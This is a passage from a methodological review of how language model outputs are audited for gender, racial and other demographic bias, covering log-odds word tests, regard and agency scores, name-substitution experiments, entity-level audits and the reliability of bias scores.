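and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

$$z=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w+a}+\dfrac{1}{y_m+a}}}.$$

For the word with counts of 40 and 10, take a prior in which it occurs 5 times in 1,000 words. Then $\delta=\ln(45/10{,}955)-\ln(15/10{,}985)\approx1.10$. The standard error is $\sqrt{1/45+1/15}\approx0.30$, so $z\approx3.7$, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The same calculation removes both of the misleading words:

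| Word | Count, women | Count, men | Prior count per 1,000 | Log-odds difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 40 | 10 | 5 | 1.10 | 3.7 |
| A rare word | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| "the" | 600 | 560 | 58 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

The size of the prior matters as well as its content. If the prior for the first word were 50 in 10,000 instead of 5 in 1,000, the word's log-odds difference would shrink to 0.41 and its z-score to 2.4. With a prior of 500 in 100,000, the z-score would be 0.9, and the word would no longer count as distinctive.

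The z-score also treats every use of a word as independent, which is rarely true. A biography that mentions yoga once will probably mention it again, so 40 uses in four biographies are much weaker evidence than one use in each of 40. An evaluator who tests 2,000 words with a threshold of 1.96 should also expect up to 100 to pass by chance.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky applied the test to language models in *Marked Personas* (2023). They asked models to describe people from stated groups and compared each group's descriptions with those of a default group that society tends to leave unmarked, such as White people or men. For a combined group such as Black women, a word counted only if it distinguished their descriptions from those of White people and also from those of men.

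### Leaving gender open and stating it

Most people who ask for a story about a doctor don't specify the doctor's gender. Mickel and colleagues therefore tested whether the differences that appear with a stated gender also appear without one. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and their method has four steps:

1. Ask for a persona and a biography of a person in a given occupation "who is a woman", "a man" or "a non-binary person", and collect 100 texts for each combination.
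2. Send the same requests without a gender, and label each text by its pronouns and titles. Continue until there are 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt, which took about 1,000 texts on average.
3. Use weighted log-odds to find the words that distinguish women from men, once for the texts with a stated gender and once for the others.
4. Remove the pronouns and measure how close the two sets of words are in meaning.

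The third step treats each occupation separately. Mickel and colleagues explain in the first version of their paper that otherwise a word like "doctor" could look female only because it comes up more often among the female engineers than among the male ones.

For the fourth step, they represented every word by its position in a word embedding. Let $C$ be the words that distinguish one gender when the prompt leaves gender open, and let $W$ and $M$ be the words for stated women and stated men. For each of the $k$ words $c_1,\dots,c_k$ in $C$, they find the nearest neighbour in a target set $T$, then average the distances $d$:

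$$N(C,T)=\frac{\min_{t\in T}d(c_1,t)+\dots+\min_{t\in T}d(c_k,t)}{k},\qquad \text{score}(C)=N(C,W)-N(C,M).$$

Suppose the words "mentor" and "yoga" distinguish the women. Their nearest neighbours among the words for stated women are 0.1 and 0.3 away, an average of 0.2. Their nearest neighbours among the words for stated men are 0.4 and 0.6 away, an average of 0.5. The score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. It is negative because the words are closer to those for stated women, and would be positive if they were closer to those for stated men.

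The method works only where a model generates enough women and men. Mickel and colleagues left out every occupation in which women or men made up less than 10% of the texts, which reduced the 63 occupations to fewer than 36 for each model. They also left out non-binary people, who appeared too rarely. The test therefore covers the jobs where the models are least skewed and can't show, for instance, how the models describe male nurses.

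Mickel and colleagues also had to adjust the log-odds test, because the original kept flagging common words such as "the" and "be". They built the prior from general English (85%) and the generated texts (15%), and tuned its size until the test stopped flagging common words. They looked for settings that gave as many significant words as possible without common ones, and chose the mixture partly because it kept differences related to gender. Passing the threshold therefore means less than it usually would, and the number of words that pass is poor evidence of how much the descriptions differ.

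The original problem may also have a simpler cause. In the published pseudocode, the formula uses the length of the second group's texts for both groups. If women's texts had 12,000 words, men's had 10,000 and "the" made up 6% of both, this version would give "the" a z-score of about 3.4. The mistake may be only in the write-up, and checking the released code would settle that.

### More women, described differently

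On average across the 63 occupations, all three models wrote more women than men, and a larger share of women than the US labour figures. GPT-4o-mini and Llama wrote more women than GPT-3.5 did, but still hardly any female plumbers or carpenters. (Mickel and colleagues report standard errors below 0.3 percentage points for these shares. With about 200 texts per occupation, the true figure is up to 3.5 points. They seem to have divided by the number of texts instead of its square root. This matters for single occupations but hardly for the overall pattern.)

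The descriptions still differed by gender in more than their pronouns. In all three models, the words that distinguished women when the prompt left gender open were closer to those used when the prompt specified a woman, and the words that distinguished men were closer to those used when it specified a man. The gap between women's and men's scores across occupations was far larger than chance would produce, with p-values below $10^{-15}$.

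The scores are less informative about how much of the difference is stereotyping. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns before the comparison, but their word lists for software engineers also contain first names such as Alice and Lucas, and nouns such as "woman" and "wife". Female names lie close to other female names in an embedding, so these words would make the scores differ even if the biographies were otherwise identical.

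They removed the names from the lists and sorted the remaining words into 1,500 clusters of similar meaning. Thirty clusters were at least 50% more common for one gender and appeared in at least three occupations in every model. Most of these were more common for women, including clusters around empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy. Clusters around sports and basketball were more common for men. One cluster contained "woman" and "female", and there was no equivalent for men, which fits the idea that English treats men as the default.

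The lists for single jobs are more mixed. Among GPT-4o-mini's software engineers, the words that distinguish women include "resilience", "advocacy" and "barriers", but also "Stanford", "award" and "PhD". The men's words include "gaming", "cycling", "startup" and the names of programming tools. Llama's male software engineers stand out for their beards, hoodies and sneakers, although the first version of the paper found that words about appearance were more often distinctive of women across occupations.

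Mickel and colleagues worry that models will spread stereotypes further if they write about more women without changing how they describe them. If 60% of the female engineers a model writes about have some stereotypical trait, raising the number of women from 20 to 80 per 100 engineers raises the number with the trait from 12 to 48 and the number without it from 8 to 32. Whether readers are worse off depends on how they respond to both increases, which the study didn't measure.

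They also report that the stereotypes strengthened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. In open prompts, the words for women moved closer to those for stated women (p = 0.034), and the words for men moved closer to those for stated men (p = 0.037). For software engineers, cooks and chefs, the score doubled for both genders. The evidence for a general trend is weak. A Bonferroni correction for two tests lowers the threshold to 0.025, which neither result meets. The set of eligible occupations also differed between the models, and two models from one company are not enough to establish an industry-wide trend.

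### Sentiment and regard

Lists of words show what differs but not whether the difference favours anyone. A sentiment classifier rates the emotional tone of a text, from negative to positive. Regard is how favourably a text portrays a person or group, which often differs from its tone. "Leila was thrilled to get her cleaning job back after the arrest" is cheerful but doesn't present Leila as someone of high standing. "The surgeon wept for the patient she had fought all night to save" is sad but portrays the surgeon favourably. An evaluator who used sentiment to measure regard would misjudge both sentences.

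*Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021) takes an approach similar to regard. It calls a negative view of a group prejudice and a positive one favouritism, and treats both as departures from neutrality. Keeping the two separate is useful because they can cancel out in an average. If half of the sentences about a group praise it and half insult it, the average is neutral, although hardly any reader would describe the text that way.

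*Im not Racist but* (2023) distinguishes between how positively or negatively a text portrays a group and the disparity in portrayal between groups. If 90% of a model's sentences about Canadians and 70% of those about Mexicans are positive, the model portrays both groups mostly positively, but with a disparity of 20 percentage points.

A classifier can introduce the bias that the evaluator is trying to measure. Classifiers learn from texts that people have rated, so if the raters thought less of cleaners than of lawyers, a regard classifier will probably give lower scores to texts about cleaners. A model that makes most of its cleaners Hispanic would then seem to write disrespectfully about Hispanic people, even if it described every cleaner with admiration. Its low score would partly reflect the skew in occupations, so the evaluation would count that skew twice.

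The error can also come from words for the group itself. Let $b_w$ and $b_m$ be the amounts by which a classifier's scores are off for women and men. Then

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(b_w-b_m).$$

Suppose texts about women score 0.05 lower than texts about men. If the classifier also scores sentences about women 0.04 lower than otherwise identical sentences about men, only 0.01 of the gap comes from the model under test. Evaluators can estimate $b_w-b_m$ by first running the classifier on such matched sentences.

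Word embeddings carry the same risk. Tests by Caliskan and colleagues showed that they absorb associations between women and family from ordinary text. The distance between two words therefore reflects both those associations and what the model wrote.

### Agency in targeted messages

Agency scores measure whether a text presents people as acting and in control. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) used an agency score to compare messages that models wrote for men and for women. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large each wrote 440 messages of about 50 words, urging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The prompts specified the audience's gender, age group and US region, and a theme such as patriotism or health. Half of the messages were for women. Some difference is expected, because the prompts specified the gender of the audience rather than of a character and asked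 for tailored messages.

For each message, Islam counted high-agency verbs ($H$) and low-agency verbs ($L$) from a published word list, and words of certainty ($C$), such as "will" and "must", and of hedging ($U$), such as "might" and "could":

$$A=\frac{H-L}{H+L},\qquad M=\frac{C-U}{C+U}.$$

The combined persuasion index is the sum of these two scores and a tenth of the number of imperatives. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for messages to women and the second is for messages to men. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

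| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency ($A$) | 0.42 / 0.60* | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Certainty ($M$) | −0.19 / −0.06* | −0.32 / −0.18* | −0.26 / −0.14* |
| Imperatives per message | 2.35 / 2.20 | 2.17 / 2.10 | 2.30 / 2.10* |
| Combined index | 0.33 / 0.56* | −0.01 / 0.12* | 0.17 / 0.23 |

Only certainty differs significantly and in the same direction in all three models. Agency is higher for men in GPT-4o's messages but slightly higher for women in the other two models' messages, and Mistral uses more imperatives for women. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from two of the three combined scores that models generally write more forceful messages for men.

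Even the result for certainty depends on a debatable choice, because Islam's list of hedges includes "can". The word is a hedge in "it can rain in May", but not in "Together, we can power", a slogan that appears in two of the lowest-scoring published messages to women. If models use this slogan more often for women, part of the measured gap in certainty comes from the slogan rather than from hedging.

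The agency score has a similar weakness. A short message with one listed verb can only score −1 or 1, and a message with none has no score. The published averages imply that only about 70 of Llama's 440 messages contained a listed verb. Some matches also seem to be mistakes. One message to older men contains the sentence "We've seen storms worsen" and gets the maximum agency score, apparently because the program counted the noun "storms" as a forceful verb.

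Islam also compared groups of stereotypical words, but this measure is partly circular. The "feminine" list includes "woman", "lady" and "girl", and the "masculine" list includes "man", "guy" and "dude", and a message to women will naturally address them as women. Islam then applied the Word Embedding Association Test to the words that distinguished messages to the two audiences, and found the women's words closer to family and the men's closer to careers. But the most distinctive nouns in Llama's messages to women included "mother" and "sister", which any embedding would place near family.

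The salutations may also explain why Llama's messages to men were significantly less formal, since those messages more often contained "dude" and "bro". In a smaller trial without themes or regions, assertive words were about four times as salient in GPT-4o's and Mistral's messages to men as in their messages to women. Each model wrote only eight messages per gender there, so a few words could produce such a ratio.

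The study's persuasion index was only weakly correlated with a standard sentiment score in all three models, so an audit of sentiment alone would probably have missed the difference in certainty.

### When the topic explains the difference

Suppose a model writes equal numbers of biographies of nurses and engineers, and makes 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers women. It uses "caring" 100 times per 10,000 words in nurses' biographies and 20 times in engineers', whatever the person's gender. Pooling the jobs gives 84 uses per 10,000 words about women and 36 about men. With a prior count of 6 in 1,000, the z-score is 4.1, which looks like clear evidence that the model describes women and men differently, even though it uses "caring" equally often for both genders within each job.

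The pooled result still accurately describes what readers see, but it doesn't show a difference in framing. The remedy would be to change who gets which job rather than how the model describes people.

A text's topic can also affect how its bias is scored. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and reports, in the voice of working people in India. They scored each sentence by whether its embedding was closer to a set of male-stereotypical sentences or to a female-stereotypical set. The male set includes "engineer" as well as "decisive", and the female set includes "caregiver" as well as "empathetic". A plain sentence about engineering may therefore count as male-stereotypical, even when the engineer is a woman.

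Kumar and colleagues include occupation type in their regression, which removes the average difference between male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. They also compare each text with an assigned personality to one for the same job and gender but no personality. Their main finding, that manipulative or callous personalities go with more gender-stereotypical language, is therefore less vulnerable to the problem than the raw scores are.

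Comparing people within an occupation, as Mickel and colleagues do, removes the most obvious confounding but not all of it. Among GPT-4o-mini's software engineers, "TensorFlow" (a tool for machine learning), "PhD" and "dissertation" distinguish the women, while "Java" and "MongoDB" (a database) distinguish the men. The model may be writing the women as AI researchers and the men as application developers, in which case much of the difference in vocabulary would come from their specialities.

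An evaluator could compare only engineers with the same speciality to test whether the model describes otherwise similar women and men differently. But the model also generates the speciality, so testing whether readers get a different impression of female and male engineers requires letting it vary. Both tests are reasonable, and a study should report which one it used.

### Harmless, accurate and stereotypical differences

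Some differences are a matter of grammar or kinship and need no correction, such as "wife" for women and "husband" for men, an example Mickel and colleagues give. Others may be accurate, such as the models' more distinctive use of "barriers" and "male-dominated" for female software engineers, since women are a minority in that job. A model that never mentioned this would treat both genders alike but leave out something true. In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues warn against using their scores to make descriptions equal regardless of context.

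They cite research showing that women are often under pressure to take on diversity work, so a biography of a female engineer who runs a diversity programme may be realistic. They still object to the pattern, because many such biographies together suggest that this work is women's responsibility. The argument against using labour figures as a target is the same.

Deciding which words are stereotypes takes judgement, and the choice can determine the conclusion. Mickel and colleagues count "awards" and "prestigious" among the worrying words for women because, they argue, stories of individual achievement hide structural obstacles. If the same words had been more common for men, an evaluator could have called them a stereotype of male competence. When a difference in either direction would count as harmful, finding one is weak evidence of harm.

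In their first version, Mickel and colleagues also sorted words into categories by hand. The mental health category consists of "mental", "health", "imposter" and "syndrome", so a text about an engineer who doubts her own ability counts as mentioning mental health. They took the category's near absence from men's texts as evidence that the models continue a stigma around men's mental health, but the same counts could equally mean that the models portray women as less confident. Words about family were more often distinctive of men, which they interpreted as a stereotype being challenged, perhaps deliberately by the developers.

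Evaluators also decide whose stereotypes to look for. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) openly takes an American perspective in choosing its groups, which include Black, Latinx, Muslim and disabled people. It counts only associations of marginalised groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes. Its list omits caste, which would be an obvious choice for an evaluator in India. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, in *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), ask developers to define harms for each context and to consider who would suffer most from them. They would also give harms to marginalised groups more weight in the final score. This weighting is defensible, but two evaluators who apply different weights to the same texts could rank two models in opposite orders.

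Asking several people to judge the texts makes the decision less dependent on one research team. Kumar and colleagues had three annotators pick the more stereotyped story in each of 100 pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66 for English and 0.69 for Hindi, where 1 is perfect. They picked the story with an assigned personality as the more stereotyped one in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi ones. These percentages support the main finding, but they don't show how often the annotators and the automatic score picked the same story. Validating the score would require comparing its choices with the annotators' pair by pair, preferably using annotators who belong to the groups in the stories.

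## Changing only the name in a fixed text

When a model writes a biography, it chooses the person's name, speciality and description together, so a difference between its female and male engineers can have several causes. Evaluators can rule out most of them with a substitution test, in which they supply a fixed text, change only the name or another cue to the person's group, and measure how the model's judgement changes. Suppose a model scores a job application at 74 out of 100 under the name Emily Walsh and at 70 under Lakisha Washington. Since the rest of the application is identical, the name must have caused the four-point difference, unless the model's scores vary at random. Researchers have run similar tests on employers and landlords since the 1960s, according to *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022).

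A substitution test, which changes only the name in a fixed text, can support a causal claim about how a model treats women. A count of generated characters can't, because the characters also differ in ways other than gender. The test also avoids the dispute over population comparators because it compares versions of the same text, and an irrelevant name should change nothing, whatever share of real engineers are women. The evaluator still has to justify assuming that the name is irrelevant, and the test doesn't show who would appear in the model's own stories.

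Models often give different answers to the same request. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, sent models identical hiring, lending and medical requests more than once, and the model they used most returned the same score only 35% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to compare the effect of changing a name with the effect of asking again, and both must be measured the same way. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores averages 2.25 times the gap between two scores, even if the model ignores names completely. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and mistook it for a substantial disparity.

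### A score for each entity

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, extended the test from a few names to thousands of entities. They ask a model to label a sentence, for example as positive, neutral or negative towards the politician it mentions. Each label $l$ has a weight $w_l$, here 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative. They record the probability that the model gives to each label, and calculate the expected value for entity $e$ in sentence $s$:

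$$x(e,s)=\sum_l w_l\,P(l\mid e,s).$$

They then standardise this value, using the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of the expected values for all entities in the same sentence:

$$\delta(e,s)=\frac{x(e,s)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

An entity's score for a task is the average of $\delta$ over the sentences in that task, and its overall score is the average of its task scores.

This example inserts the names of three politicians, one at a time, into the sentence "Reporters described the speech by this politician as routine". The expected values below have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.163.

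| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Expected value | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.2 | +1.22 |
| Politician B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Politician C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.8 | −1.22 |

"Neutral" is the most likely label for all three, so a user who saw only the model's final answer would notice no difference. The score can detect a leaning even when it doesn't change the answer.

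Standardising also removes the size of the effect within a sentence. If the expected values were 2.02, 2.00 and 1.98, the three scores would still be +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Over many sentences, a small gap that always favours the same politician can therefore produce a higher average than a large gap that often changes direction.

The scores also depend on which entities are chosen. Replacing politician C with one whose expected value is 2.6 lowers A's score from +1.22 to −0.27, although A's own expected value does not change. Because the scores in each sentence always average zero, a model equally biased in favor of every politician would get the same scores as an unbiased one.

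### Politicians, countries and companies

Elbouanani and colleagues applied the score to 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. Each type of entity had four tasks, such as rating a politician's leadership or a company's financial risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, with instructions to make the right label clear from the sentence alone. The audit covered 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families, the newest from April 2025. Each model labelled every sentence in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the prompt. This gave 192 results for each pairing of an entity with a sentence, and about 1.9 billion in total. The significance tests sensibly use one average per entity, because so many results would make almost any difference significant.

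The audit checked its artificial sentences against natural text from news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. It replaced the original entity in each text with each of the others in turn, then compared the scores with those from new artificial sentences for the same task. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 across seven models, and most were above 0.8. This is good evidence that the models rank entities similarly in both kinds of text, though a correlation can't show that the effects are equally large. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the natural text to remove clues such as gender and place. Of the audit's 12 tasks, only the sentiment task had a check of this kind, and none of the checks involved countries, which showed the largest differences.

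The table gives the main results. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

| Groups compared | Mean scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing to centrist politicians / right-wing and far-right | 0.040 / −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Female / male politicians | 0.075 / −0.019 | 0.99 |
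| Western industrialised countries / Global South | 0.277 / −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies / Global South | 0.045 / −0.023 | 0.60 |
| Retail companies / other companies | 0.054 / −0.006 | 0.52 |

Companies in defence, pharmaceuticals and real estate averaged −0.044. Jacinda Ardern had the highest score of any politician (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87). Country scores ranged from +0.62 for Sweden to −1.26 for North Korea.

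Cohen's d can be large even when the model's answers change little. The gap between politicians of the left and right is 0.092. If a typical sentence had the same spread as the worked example, this gap would equal about 0.015 points on the scale from 1 to 3. The d is large because most politicians' averages are very close together.

The causal argument is also weaker for comparisons between groups of real people. Changing "Ardern" to "Trump" changes the label probabilities, but the two differ in gender, party, country and much else. In the set of politicians, women make up 32% of the left-wing group and 12% of the far-right group, so some of the gender gap must come from politics. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that politics accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.094 gap. Fame and nationality could account for more.

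Overall scores can hide opposite results. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on sentences about breaches of international law. Far-right politicians scored below the rest on the intent behind their policies (−0.131 against 0.017) but slightly above them on leadership (0.017 against −0.003).

The average absolute score was 0.203 in English and less than half that in Russian and Chinese, but the models generally favored the same groups in all three languages. Larger models had somewhat larger scores than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076). Elbouanani and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduces bias from 0.432 to 0.346. The evidence for this is thin, because they class the effect size of 0.086 as negligible, and the same two averages appear in their comparison of how much scores vary between languages, so one pair may be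 a copying error.

Most of these entities aren't protected groups. Only the table's comparison between female and male politicians concerns the kind of attribute that most bias probes study, though unequal treatment of companies or right-wing politicians may also matter a great deal. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may also reflect knowledge rather than prejudice, but they argue that a model should ignore what it knows about North Korea when the sentence alone determines the answer.

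The sentences probably don't always determine the correct label. The models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.77 for sentiment towards politicians, but only 0.47 for leadership and 0.38 for the severity of companies' regulatory violations. Either the models are poor at these tasks or several labels are defensible, in which case a model that uses background knowledge to choose between them isn't clearly making a mistake. Replacing every name with a placeholder didn't significantly change accuracy.

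### Emergency calls with one detail changed

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested protected attributes directly. They gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked how urgently the police should respond, on a scale from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

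Five of the 15 pairs of calls varied religion, five varied gender and five varied race. For religion, one version added Islamic dress or a Muslim name. For gender, one version replaced a man with a woman. For race, one version described the suspect as a Black man, and the other didn't mention race. Each model judged both versions 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications across all models.

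Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. Models almost always gave these calls the second-highest priority in both versions, and the average difference between versions was 0.015 levels. In the other nine pairs, where the right priority was less obvious, the average difference was 0.207 levels. The versions differed by half a level or more in 34 of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, all involving these ambiguous calls.

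The near-zero results show that the cue hardly ever changed the final answer in clear cases. They can't rule out a smaller influence, because Guey and colleagues recorded only the chosen level, not the probabilities behind it.

Averaged over all the pairs and ignoring direction, the difference was 0.193 for religion, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. The direction depended on the call, as these averages over the 11 models show:

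| Call | Change | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag at a subway station | Muslim cue added | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim cue added | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Caller reports being followed home | Victim is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Caller reports being followed home | Suspect described as Black | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect described as Black | +0.116 | +0.062 |
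| Stolen bicycle | Suspect described as Black | −0.029 | +0.022 |
| One person hits another in the street | Woman instead of man | 0 | 0 |

The same Muslim cue led models to give the abandoned bag a higher priority and the man near the monument a lower one. The drop for the man comes mostly from a few models, especially Claude, which lowered his priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. The rise for the bag is more general, with nine of the 11 models raising its priority in English.

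For race, only the two larger English effects were statistically significant, and their cause is unclear because no call described the suspect as White. A model might respond to any physical description of a suspect, whatever the race. The gender pairs don't have this problem because both versions specify a gender.

Small p-values in this study also warrant some caution. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most randomness, and the 30 repetitions used only ten different opening and closing phrases, so the repetitions provide little more information than ten separate tests. With five calls per attribute, different calls could easily change the order of religion, gender and race, and Guey and colleagues warn against reading that order as a general ranking.

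### One name, several signals

The emergency calls stated the suspect's race outright. Most substitution tests instead signal race through a name, which can also convey class, age, religion and nationality. Even if the name certainly changed the model's judgement, its racial signal may not have been the cause.

In five surveys, Crabtree and colleagues asked 11,530 people in the United States for their impressions of 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. Respondents associated White and Asian names with the most education and income, followed by Black names and then Hispanic ones. One of the surveys stated the person's education, and respondents still assigned people with Black names to a lower social class than people with White names. The gap was much smaller when the stated degree was from an Ivy League university. If a model rejects more applicants with Black names, it could therefore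 be responding to race, to presumed class or to both, and adding a degree to the application doesn't fully separate the two.

Choosing names that people reliably recognise as Black can make this worse. Gaddis (2017) found that names more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, are less likely to seem Black than names like DaShawn and Tanisha. An evaluator who keeps only the names most often recognised as Black therefore tends to select names that also signal lower class.

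*What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre, 2020) points out that researchers had tested whether the names they used signalled race, but not whether people associated them with particular ages. Names can also signal different things in different countries. Gautam and colleagues note that people in Germany associate the name Kevin with a lower social class.

Ten volunteers who rated the names in *AgentFairBench* judged the Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people in 95% of ratings. Morla and colleagues therefore decline to interpret any result for those names as an effect of race. The volunteers also associated Black names with lower status in 56% of ratings, but never did so for White names. Names of White men still received the lowest hiring scores wherever the models showed a significant difference, so presumed class doesn't explain the audit's main result. The gap between the highest and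 lowest groups was small, at 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Names can affect how models treat even real people. In the audit of politicians, the pairs that models treated most alike often shared little except a first name, such as the Polish politicians Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz. For lesser-known politicians, the models may be reacting more to the first name than to anything the person has done.

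How much these extra signals matter depends on the claim. A real applicant called Lakisha Washington applies under her whole name, so a prediction of how a model would treat her should include the combined effect of all its signals. A claim about race alone requires several names per group, preferably matched on perceived class and age.

Control names can help isolate one signal. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, compared Chilean surnames associated with the elite with common surnames, and added a group of rare surnames because elite ones also tend to be unusual. When eight models guessed a person's university and school, all of them were more likely to give a prestigious answer for elite surnames than for rare ones. The same models then assessed otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. For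 five of them, the difference between elite and common surnames was practically zero (within 0.10 standard deviations), and the other three showed no consistent preference for elite surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated surnames with status most strongly, but its assessments did not reflect this association.

Stating race explicitly avoids the extra signals in a name, but it also changes the test. Young and Matthews (2026) suggest in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that models may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race. The choice of cue often affects the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), a single-cue test disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

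Young and Matthews used both names and explicit labels in medical cases about pain, with at least two names per group in their first study. Their second study was larger and covered 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, whether a name or a label identified the patient. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on treatment is weaker because the first study couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended opioids.

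## Whether bias scores are stable and mean what they claim

Swapping a name for an explicit label can reverse the result of a substitution test, and any other choice in a bias probe might also change it. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 times whether women make good engineers, and it answers yes every time. The result has perfect reliability because it is the same on every measurement. It may still have poor construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. If training has taught the model only the acceptable answer to this question, the score doesn't measure sexism. It may also have poor predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts behaviour in use, such as how the model writes reference letters for female engineers.

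### The same statements under different conditions

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested reliability by keeping the content fixed and varying the prompt. They used 200 English statements that link a group to a stereotypical trait, and presented each statement in 401 prompt templates that varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the perspective, the sentiment and the wording. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave 641,600 answers in total.

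In one experiment, each model was asked whether it agreed with each statement, using five wordings with the same meaning. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement. On a subset of 320 pairs, answers differed in 6.3% of cases across three identical requests at temperature zero, and in an average of 10.5% across three different wordings. The difference is statistically clear (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5 points), but more than half of the instability would have appeared without any change of wording.

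A model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, but only one wording changed the ranking of the models much. Changing the task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues rewrote the same statements as items in the style of four existing benchmarks, nine of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once. Some of those models were nearly tied, but for five of the nine pairs the reversal was larger than chance would explain.

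Spreading the same number of requests over many templates reduces the error. With 200 answers per model, an audit that used a single template missed the average over 360 templates by 10.6 points and put 20.6% of the pairs of models in the wrong order. An audit that drew its 200 answers at random from all the templates missed the average by 1.9 points and put 4.8% of the pairs in the wrong order. For an entity count, this suggests generating ten stories from each of 30 prompts rather than 300 from one. However, the average over the 360 templates isn't the true level of bias, because Gan and colleagues chose the templates for breadth, not for resemblance to what users ask.

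### The noise floor

Evaluators often translate an English bias test and compare the scores across languages. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) asked how large a gap the same procedure produces when the language stays the same, and called this gap the noise floor.

The test had 362 English items, each with a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical continuation. In one, a nurse finishes a night shift, and either "she" or "he" is exhausted from caring for patients. If $\ell(s^+)$ and $\ell(s^-)$ are the average log-probabilities per token that a model gives to the two continuations, the score is

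$$SS=\frac{e^{\ell(s^+)}}{e^{\ell(s^+)}+e^{\ell(s^-)}}.$$

The bias score is 0.5 if the model has no preference and rises towards 1 if it prefers the stereotype. Ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters averaged 0.536 in English. Each scored lower in all seven other languages, which seems to indicate less stereotyping in those languages.

To find the noise floor, Kumar machine-translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English, and scored the results. If $\bar d_\pi$ is a model's average change in score after the round trip through language $\pi$, the floor is

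$$F=\tfrac13\sum_{\pi}|\bar d_\pi|.$$

The variation from rewording was typically 0.008. The drop for Spanish was 0.007, so it could easily be noise. The drops for Hindi (0.030), Swahili (0.029) and Korean (0.026) were clearly larger than this variation, and those for French, Chinese and Arabic were borderline.

Most of the floor comes from the limited number of items. If the changes in single items have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their average over $n$ items will still be about $\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ away from zero, where $\pi$ here is the number 3.14. With $\sigma=0.20$ and 360 items, this is 0.008.

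To check whether the test could detect a real change, Kumar also added artificial shifts of known size to the reworded English scores. The test detected 94% of shifts of 0.06 but only 19% of shifts of 0.02. Detecting the smaller shift 80% of the time would take about 850 items.

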